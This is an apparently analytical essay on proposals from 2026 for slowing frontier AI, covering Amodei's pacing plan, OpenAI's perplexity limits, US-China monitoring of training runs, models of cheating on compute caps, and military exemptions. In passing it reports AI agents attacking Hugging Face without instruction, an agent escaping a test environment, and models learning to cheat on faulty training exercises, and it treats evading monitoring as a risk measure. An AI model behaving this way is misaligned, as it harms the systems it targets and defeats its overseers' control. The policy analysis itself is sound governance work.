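In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. They eventually agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground, where checking was hardest. Governments could make a similar compromise on AI by exempting military data centres, or by setting the cap high enough that satellites could find most violators. Either would make an agreement easier to reach, and the military exemption would most benefit the countries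 with the largest secret programmes.

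## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

In 2026 the companies that train frontier models began asking for limits themselves, though much milder ones than those in any of these treaties. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and several governments then made their own proposals. Most of these have no penalty for breaking the rules, and some leave out who would check compliance.

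### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI since about the summer, and progress had sped up sharply. The second was that during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

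By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that they have done so. Training would continue. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
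3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei says the second step will need government help because parts of it are "legally challenging". He presumably means competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Evaluators inside a company could learn things that satellites can't detect, such as which model its researchers are using. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators can only report what they find, and METR, for example, can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

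Amodei relies on reputation instead of a penalty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This puts pressure on companies that compete with Anthropic for staff, but it would have little effect on a Chinese laboratory or a military project.

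### The November sequel

The sequel, published on 30 November, adds an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let government agencies or licensed testers examine it, and host embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes the June order against his company.

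The outline would also limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to develop the next one. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled these waiting periods in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His median estimates of the delay are:

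| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The delays can exceed a single waiting period because each new model has to wait in turn. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

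Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

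The two assessments are compatible. A company that starts a training run six weeks late may release a product six weeks late, which matters to its customers. But its researchers keep working in the meantime and can use what they discover in the delayed run. The AI Futures Project estimates that this makes up about 95 per cent of the six weeks. A limit on large training runs would have the same weakness unless it also restricted research.

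For this reason Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei puts more trust in blocking models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, but somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disputes about this. He still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because he trusts companies even less to judge their own risks.

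Under Amodei's outline, evaluators and a federal agency would check compliance, and the agency could shut a project down. Until Congress makes the outline law, American companies can ignore it. Foreign developers could ignore it even after that, unless they needed American chips or customers.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI wants to limit a model's ability instead of the computing power used to train it. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits that would use perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

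To measure perplexity, a tester gives a model some text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would set a minimum score for all developers. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, laboratories would commit not to cross each common limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do.

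Unlike a fixed compute cap, this limit would not loosen as algorithms improved. A better algorithm would lower the model's perplexity, so the developer would reach the limit sooner.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's sequel. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

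#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His main objection is that perplexity misses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises solving problems and learns from rewards. He compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's own index of overall ability, using figures reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026):

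| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two, and let o3 through.

According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training methods, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A company could, for example, neglect the kinds of text in the test and train harder on mathematics and code. An inspector could choose the test text and keep it secret, but would still have to determine whether the developer had deliberately weakened the model's predictions. That would mean examining the training data and methods, which are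 among a company's most valuable secrets.

His last objection is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage of training. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that learns to cheat on a badly designed exercise may go on cheating elsewhere.

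Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica likewise thinks that AI's share of the research and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as performance scores. These measures are closer to what people fear but harder to turn into a rule, because each depends on someone's choice of tests. Two hostile governments could probably agree more easily on a chip count, though it is a much worse guide to danger.

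Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so Kaplan has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. His figures are still hard to dismiss because the losses he cites come from OpenAI itself.

Whoever checks compliance would also need access to models that companies have not released. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above the company's best public model. Outsiders learned this only because Anthropic chose to publish it. A company that quietly crossed an agreed limit could keep the model for its own research, the use that most worries Amodei.

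### Washington and London

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, reports that the White House pushed back on Amodei's first essay within two days, although Altman and Elon Musk had quickly endorsed it. Goertzel thinks the essay was never meant to succeed.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that ignored the accord would face no legal penalty, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to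 make it binding. Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

The British government has asked for more but has less power to get it. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

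The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a sensible place to start. But it works by consensus, has no inspectors or courts, and issues declarations that are not legally binding. Burnham has not said who would carry out the independent checks or what would happen to a country that refused them. Unless the final text changes this, any member could ignore the compact and face nothing worse than embarrassment.

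Britain could bind companies on its territory, including Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the part of the plan that a British court could enforce will have to come later.

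### Washington and Beijing

In his sequel, Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the United States and China set up during a state visit in September. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither government put this in a written statement.

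Neither government has published a limit on training, so there is nothing yet to inspect and no violation to punish. Either country can ignore the guardrails by interpreting them differently from the other. The hotline is more concrete and could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it would not prevent the model involved from being trained.

#### Warning each other about training runs

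The two governments could go further and warn each other before large training runs. An article in the online defence and foreign policy magazine *War on the Rocks* (2026) argues that this mutual monitoring would suit both countries only if neither expected a short lead in AI to bring lasting dominance.

A warning helps only if the country receiving it can respond usefully. Suppose China learns of an American training run that will put it behind. China would need *c* months to catch up, and the United States would need *d* months to make its lead permanent. If *c* is smaller than *d*, China can respond by working harder on its own models. If *c* is larger, China cannot catch up in time and has to choose between attacking the project and accepting American dominance.

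Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so we can set *c* at nine months. If dominance takes two years to secure, China has 15 months to spare, and both sides can risk sharing information. If dominance takes only three months, the warning mainly gives China a reason to attack and a deadline for doing so. The United States would foresee this and keep the training run secret.

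The outcome depends on what each government believes about *d*. If only the leader expects a short lead to be decisive, it will hide its project to protect that advantage. If only the follower expects this, the leader may share information in good faith and end up helping an attacker. Cooperation requires both governments to believe that a short lead would not be decisive, and to believe that the other agrees.

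So far, leads in AI have lasted months and nobody has turned one into permanent control, which favours the cooperative case. That case is also stronger if, as Mazarr expects, superintelligence arrives in many uneven steps. But Amodei wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that process could make a short lead decisive. Governments will therefore be harder to persuade to warn each other if they find his argument for pacing convincing.

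Waiting periods might ease this problem. If neither country could use a new model for AI research for the first 60 to 90 days, the leader would need longer to pull away, so *d* would rise. But each side would have to trust that the other was waiting, because satellites cannot show which model a country's researchers are using.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Both could detect a launch anyway, so there was little point in lying. A similar agreement for AI training would be harder to check, because a rival cannot see a training run begin. The run may not be large, since some frontier models now take little compute, and reinforcement learning can make an old model much stronger without new pretraining. Advance notice would therefore work best for big runs at known sites. The only penalty for an unannounced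 run would be whatever the other country chose to do about it, and the country better at hiding its runs would get more from the agreement than it gave.

### Who benefits from voluntary pacing

Critics suspect that companies ask for limits because limits would protect them. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and concludes from this that no AI company can be trusted to restrain the industry. He also asks why Amodei, if he is so worried, has not delayed the share sale.

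Whether pacing protects the leader depends on the kind of limit. If one company is four months ahead of another and both obey a fixed ceiling for a year, the follower reaches the ceiling four months after the leader, and the lead is gone. If every company must instead wait 60 days before using a new model for research, both lose about the same time and the gap stays roughly the same. OpenAI's ceilings would therefore tend to help followers, while Amodei's waiting period is better for the leader. Much would depend on the drafting, though. If the wait applied only to models better than any existing model, a follower could catch up without waiting.

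Testing and embedded evaluators also cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost a large one. Amodei's outline is aimed at frontier companies, so a start-up might avoid these costs for years, but it would have to start paying them just as it became a serious competitor.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company is making real sacrifices. A commenter called RogerDearnaley, under the LessWrong post on the delay, noted that it was also moving many researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work. Amodei says that Anthropic has sacrificed revenue or much of its lead at many points. But Anthropic chose these sacrifices and can stop making them whenever it likes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about the summer's temporary slowdowns, and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead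 of ad hoc decisions.

A company that slows down may also help competitors that do not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would be safer if everyone slowed down. OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, came "at a real competitive cost". Downes (2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public debate the company wants. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the usual remedy, a simultaneous and verified pause by laboratories in several countries.

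A six-week delay equals about a quarter of a six-month lead over China, or an eighth of a twelve-month lead. A handful of such delays could use up the lead if research actually stopped each time and Chinese developers kept going. Amodei proposes keeping export controls in place while seeking an agreement with China, so that Chinese companies cannot easily exploit an American slowdown. He also rejects a complete pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

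His own numbers make this difficult. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but the lead he describes is shorter than that. To gain that time without falling behind, the United States would have to hold China back further or persuade it to slow down too. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate a full treaty. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China by other means.

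In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project also makes a less ambitious suggestion, that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation before any international deal. American regulators could then start with companies whose offices, staff and data centres are within their reach, and find out which checks work before asking China to accept them. But each month of slowdown imposed this way would shorten the American lead, so Congress would probably want to know early whether China intended to follow.

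## Who gains and who loses when a cap is enforced

A limit that bound China as well as American companies would need an enforcer, and any enforcer could punish some violators much more easily than others. Critics of compute caps expect them to benefit strong states, secret projects, armies and the enforcer itself. Supporters have a serious reply to each worry, but some of the replies conflict with each other.

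### Strong states and weak ones

A threat to bomb a data centre is believable only if the target can't do much in return. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007 and suffered little for it, whereas nobody has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since it tested a bomb. An enforcer that threatened the United States or China would risk nuclear war over a training run, so it would probably threaten only weaker countries.

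Such selective enforcement would be unfair and would miss most of the danger. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) quotes an estimate that the United States and China control 90 per cent of the world's computing power, so a cap that bound only the other countries would cover about a tenth of it.

A strong state may not need to break a rule if it can write the rule in its own favour. For example, the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips makes it easier for Microsoft than for a Malaysian company to equip a data centre in Malaysia. The drafters of a cap could similarly favour their own side through its exemptions, its definition of a FLOP or its treatment of existing models.

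Supporters reply that two powers that both fear the technology can restrain each other. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would cheat if it understood that superintelligence would kill its own people too. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die. Plan A depends on a similar shared interest. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

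Two such powers may not need to threaten each other with bombs. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two countries, makes the penalty for cheating simply the end of the pause. In its main example, each country gets the following payoff:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

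A country that cheats without getting caught gains 0.7, because its payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up in a race worth 1.0. The cheating country is then 1.5 worse off than if it had complied, without any use of military force. The payoffs are invented, but the threat of a restarted programme could work between nuclear powers, unlike air strikes.

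The threat to restart must also be believable. In the table it is, because racing (1.0) is better than waiting while the rival advances (0.6). Under Gan's more pessimistic assumptions, a full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat would not be believable until about six months of safety research had made a race safer.

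Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence is suicide, which creates a problem for enforcing a cap. If they are right, a government has little reason to cheat, but it also has no reason to respond to cheating by building superintelligence itself. It would have to use force, which could also be suicidal if the cheating government had nuclear weapons. Mutual fear therefore works best when both governments are frightened enough to stop and neither believes the other would back down.

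At present, neither Washington nor Beijing has much confidence in the other. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm, or that Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. Better verification could help with the first problem, but the second would remain even if every inspection worked perfectly.

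### The reward for secrecy

A hidden project with a few thousand chips would trail far behind the largest companies in an open race, but under a cap those companies would stop, and the project could overtake them at its existing pace.

A government deciding whether to cheat could use a simple expected-value test. Cheating pays if

s × G > d × L

where s is the chance that the project succeeds undetected, G is the gain from success, d is the chance of detection and L is the penalty. The two chances can add up to less than 100 per cent, because a project may also fail without anyone noticing.

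Suppose that a hidden project has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding undetected, a 50 per cent chance of getting caught and a 20 per cent chance of failing quietly. Success is worth 100 points, and losing control of the AI would cost its owner 500. All these numbers are made up to show how the test works:

| Who is cheating | Average value of success | Penalty | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
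|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak state that others could bomb or blockade | 100 | 150 | 30 | 75 | No |
| A nuclear power that faces only sanctions | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The same nuclear power, if it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control | 40 | 40 | 12 | 20 | No |

In the last row, success is worth 40 points (90 per cent of 100, minus 10 per cent of 500). Without a cap, such a small project might have a 1 per cent chance of coming out ahead, so even the nuclear power would have no reason to try.

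In this example, the nuclear power should stop cheating once it thinks the chance of losing control is above about 5.6 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect cheating imagine leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. With those odds, cheating still scores higher, by 21 points to 20. Fear therefore does reduce the gain from cheating, but how much depends on what each government believes. Leaders who see the least danger have the most reason to cheat, so the people running a hidden project would probably be less careful than those who had stopped.

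In Aarne and Petrie's model, a modest fear of catastrophe can keep an agreement stable. They assume that losing to a rival is as bad as catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic, since leaders would presumably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Correcting this assumption makes cheating somewhat more tempting, because a failed attempt might end in defeat rather than catastrophe.

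#### How much detection is enough

Inspectors can deter cheating without being likely to catch it. In Gan's main example, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. But if a country cheated anyway, perhaps because its leaders misjudged the odds, it would have a 68 per cent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would agree to pay for.

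Detection also has to come early enough for the honest side to respond. Gan assumes that the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader. Because the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, an attempt that starts after one year takes 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years takes 5.7. Deterring cheating therefore requires more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it means they never sign.

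An agreement that also stopped the growth in computing power would avoid this problem, at least in the model. Plan A deliberately lets computing power grow, so it would depend more heavily on cheap and fast monitoring.

Deterring cheating is even harder when countries are evenly matched, because each has less time to respond if the other cheats. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind in ability, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Evenly matched countries might still find it easier to reach a fair bargain.

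#### What slows a hidden project

A secret project can't recruit openly, and its researchers lose most of their contact with colleagues elsewhere. It also gradually runs out of ideas to copy once the leader stops. Gan's calibration implies that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. The follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same level of ability.

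In one of Gan's scenarios, a follower country cheats throughout a three-year pause and overtakes the leader, which never responds. But when the pause ends on schedule, the leader restarts, and in less than four months it becomes the first to build AI better than the top human experts. Cheating then helps the follower only if it can do something decisive with its temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's computers.

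These brakes would weaken if AI took over most of the research or if spies stole a finished model.

#### Why some think a pause cannot hold

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum essay, argues that cheating is the rational choice even for a government that takes the danger seriously. Rivals normally cooperate because they expect to meet again and can punish each other later. According to the essay, superintelligence would remove this reason to cooperate, because the winner would never have to face punishment.

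The author adds that no government can know how likely its rival is to cheat successfully, so it should choose the option it would regret least if things went as badly as possible. A country that paused while its rival won would lose its independence for ever, while one caught cheating would suffer sanctions or air strikes, which are bad but limited. By that rule, a country should cheat, however small the chance that its rival is doing so.

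A commenter replied that the country that cheats may lose too, if AIs end up in charge. This seems right, and it removes the argument's main support. If cheating can also end in extinction, the worst case is terrible either way and the rule no longer favours cheating. The rule is also strange advice in general, since it ignores probabilities. Few people would give up driving just because they could regret a car journey more than staying at home.

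The author answered that outsiders could not tell whether a rival's computers were doing safety research or forbidden work. This is a real problem for agreements that pause dangerous research but leave large clusters running. The author accepts that limits on the clusters themselves are easier to check, but these limits work only as long as dangerous abilities still require a lot of computing power.

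### When the armed forces are exempt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that some AI chips may be in sensitive military facilities, so a cap might stop civilian work while classified work continued. The public would then lose the benefits of better civilian models, for instance in medical research, without gaining much safety.

Frontier models are already moving onto military networks. Gupta reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes an earlier deal of this kind, which includes limits on domestic surveillance. Fudan University sees the beginnings of a permanent system that lets the armed forces keep upgrading their models and connecting them to operational data.

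Outsiders can also see less of this work than before. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum that keeps responsibility for military AI within the military and intelligence chains of command. According to Fudan University, the Biden administration had put more emphasis on testing by civilian institutions. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible military AI in February, but the United States and China declined. The declaration contained 20 principles and did not provide for inspections, and governments that refuse even this are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into their most secret data centres.

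The best reply is that armies depend on commercial AI developers. The Pentagon uses models those developers trained, so if they stopped training larger ones, its classified networks would stop getting them. An exemption that let armed forces run existing models but not train new ones would weaken the cap much less than a general exemption.

This protection might not last, though. A cap would leave many skilled researchers without frontier work and many chips without customers, and a defence ministry could hire the researchers and rent the chips. If its data centres were exempt from inspection, outsiders could not tell whether the ministry was running old models or training new ones. The pause would then bind only civilians, and the whole field would move to the armed forces, chiefly those of the United States and China.

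Limits on training also don't cover much of what matters to an army. A general who wanted to seize power, for example, could use a model that was already installed. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control of military computing, notes that most compute governance concentrates on developing models. The study gives equal weight to running them in operations.

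### The power to inspect and to switch off

An inspectorate that could find and stop every forbidden training run would be very powerful. It would see how rival countries build their models, and it could shut down computers their economies depend on. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* divides enforcement into terminating a computation and recovering control, and requires that an order to stop also cover later attempts to restart the work. In practice, the enforcer would need authority over any building where the owner might try again.

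Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* shows how broad such powers could be. The inspecting agency may order a pause in a whole class of training runs until it considers them safe. It may also extend its review of a proposed run any number of times. A country that thinks the delay is excessive can appeal, but only to the agency's own director or the Executive Council. The article does protect trade secrets by forbidding the agency to share information about declared runs unless it finds a violation.

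Some critics think this danger is worse than the one a cap would prevent. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 forum post, argued that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny by too much. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, from the same debate, predicted that demands for regulation would grow as AI improved, and might eventually include an indefinite pause. Powers that governments granted for five years could then become permanent.

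Without an enforced cap, power may become even more concentrated. Only a handful of companies and a few states can train frontier models, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and control of data and computing power helps the leaders stay ahead. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, until the leader can overpower everyone else. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race could undermine liberal democracy even if a democratic country won, because a few people would control the result. A race could also end in war before anyone wins. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

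An enforcer has a different kind of power from the winner of a race to superintelligence. It can stop other people from using computers, which would let it blackmail them, but it can't design weapons or run an economy by switching off chips. The winner of the race could perhaps do both. An enforcer also depends on its members for money, staff and information, which they can withdraw if it misbehaves, whereas a government with superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation.

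The difference between the enforcer's power and the winner's largely disappears if the enforcer can exempt itself. A government that could disable everyone else's chips while secretly training its own models would have both. Military exemptions are therefore more dangerous than they look, because the states with the most classified computers would probably also run the inspections.

The comparison also depends on how likely superintelligence is. If progress levels off, an open race will make some companies very rich, but a worldwide inspectorate would have been the larger threat to freedom. If AI can soon take over its own development, a badly run inspectorate is probably the lesser danger. People who disagree about caps often agree about the risks of a powerful enforcer but not about how likely superintelligence is.

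### American objections to a treaty

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that any treaty would work against the United States. American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in models and chips, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. Dodge and Hochberg compare such a treaty to the Treaty of Versailles, whose other signatories knew that Germany was violating it and did nothing.

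They also think that verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. That is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a compute cap only requires inspectors to know how much computation went into training a model.

Their point about courts is stronger. Companies in the United States face lawsuits, journalists and employees who are free to leave, so a large violation would be hard to keep quiet. But the American government could use classified data centres, where most of these safeguards are weaker, and it has far more chips to hide than China does. The United States has also stretched treaty rules before, when its navy built heavier aircraft carriers under the Washington Naval Treaty.

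Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access rather than rely on a treaty. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in these could last five to ten years. But they also describe how chips are smuggled through Singapore and how Chinese customers rent American chips over the internet. If export controls are this easy to evade, they are no more reliable than a treaty. They also don't slow American developers, which suits someone who fears only Chinese AI but does nothing for someone who fears that any superintelligence would escape control.

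The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes a related argument about hacking. The nuclear treaty worked partly because Washington could promise to protect countries that gave up the bomb. It can't offer similar protection against constant cyberattacks, so no sensible leader would give up good defensive software. But most proposed caps would let defenders keep the models they already have. They would lose only the next generation, as would attackers who complied with the cap. A hidden project that trained a better hacking model would still be a serious danger.

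Some opponents of unilateral limits support an international agreement. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, reject an American ban on new data centres as "unilateral disarmament". Companies facing a domestic ban could build abroad or get more out of their existing data centres. Leahy and Alfour write for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and want a worldwide ban that takes effect only after enough countries have joined. They would punish countries outside the agreement with steadily harsher measures, from export controls to embargoes, and recognise a right of self-defence against anyone pursuing superintelligence.

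### Countries that depend on someone else's AI

Middle powers, such as India, South Korea and Brazil, could lose under both a cap and an open race. They buy most of their chips, models and cloud services from abroad, and Gupta gives examples of how foreign suppliers can withhold a service. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink there. In 2026, Planet Labs withheld satellite pictures of Iran at the White House's request. India's national AI programme has more than 38,000 graphics chips, all of them foreign, and 90 per cent of the country's AI computing runs on American servers.

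Gupta worries most that a supplier could quietly slow a model's answers or replace it with a weaker version during a conflict, and the customer might never be able to prove it. A low compute cap would make dependence on suppliers harder to escape, because a country without a good model of its own could no longer legally train one. But a cap that bound the superpowers would also protect middle powers from a rival with superintelligence, which they could not match.

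Forethought, a research organisation, suggests ways for these countries to keep some leverage. They could build factories, robots and power plants that an AI economy needs, and those with nuclear weapons could keep forces able to survive a first strike. The United States could also put data centres where its partners could destroy them if it broke a promise to share AI. This would give a partner real influence only if it was prepared to attack American property and face the consequences.

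Some middle powers already have non-military leverage. Both superpowers need Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips, so the Netherlands and South Korea could demand a share of control before agreeing to help enforce a cap. Most other middle powers have nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

### Ways to make a cap fairer

Sharing the keys that license chips would stop one government from using the off-switch alone, but it could also let any keyholder block the others. Aarne and Petrie describe two other protections. Chips could always allow a basic amount of computing, which they compare to a bill of rights, so that even a hostile keyholder could not shut down small users. Or the rules could work like a ratchet, able to loosen but never tighten, which would prevent later abuse. But a ratchet would leave no way to tighten the rules if a new danger appeared, and better algorithms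 may eventually make the basic allowance enough to train a forbidden model.

Inspecting every country's military sites on the same terms would do more than any other remedy to stop the strongest states from exempting themselves. But equal terms are hard to define. Suppose each side may inspect ten military data centres a year. If one country has 20 and the other has 100, inspectors will see half of the first country's sites and a tenth of the second's. Inspecting the same percentage of each country's sites would be fairer, but each side would have to reveal how many it had. Chips that report only whether a rule has been broken could limit what else inspectors learn, but they would not reveal a site that the government had left off its list.

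Compensation might persuade weaker countries to accept unequal limits. Scher points to the civilian technology that the nuclear treaty offered, and the AI equivalent would be access to existing models. MIRI's earlier draft treaty includes a promise to seek to preserve the benefits of AI, but only in the preamble, which normally creates no specific duty. Gupta's examples suggest that a subscription would be poor compensation, because the provider could degrade it or cut it off. A copy of the model running on local chips would be worth more, but it would be harder to take back if the country cheated, so the enforcer would lose some of its power to punish.

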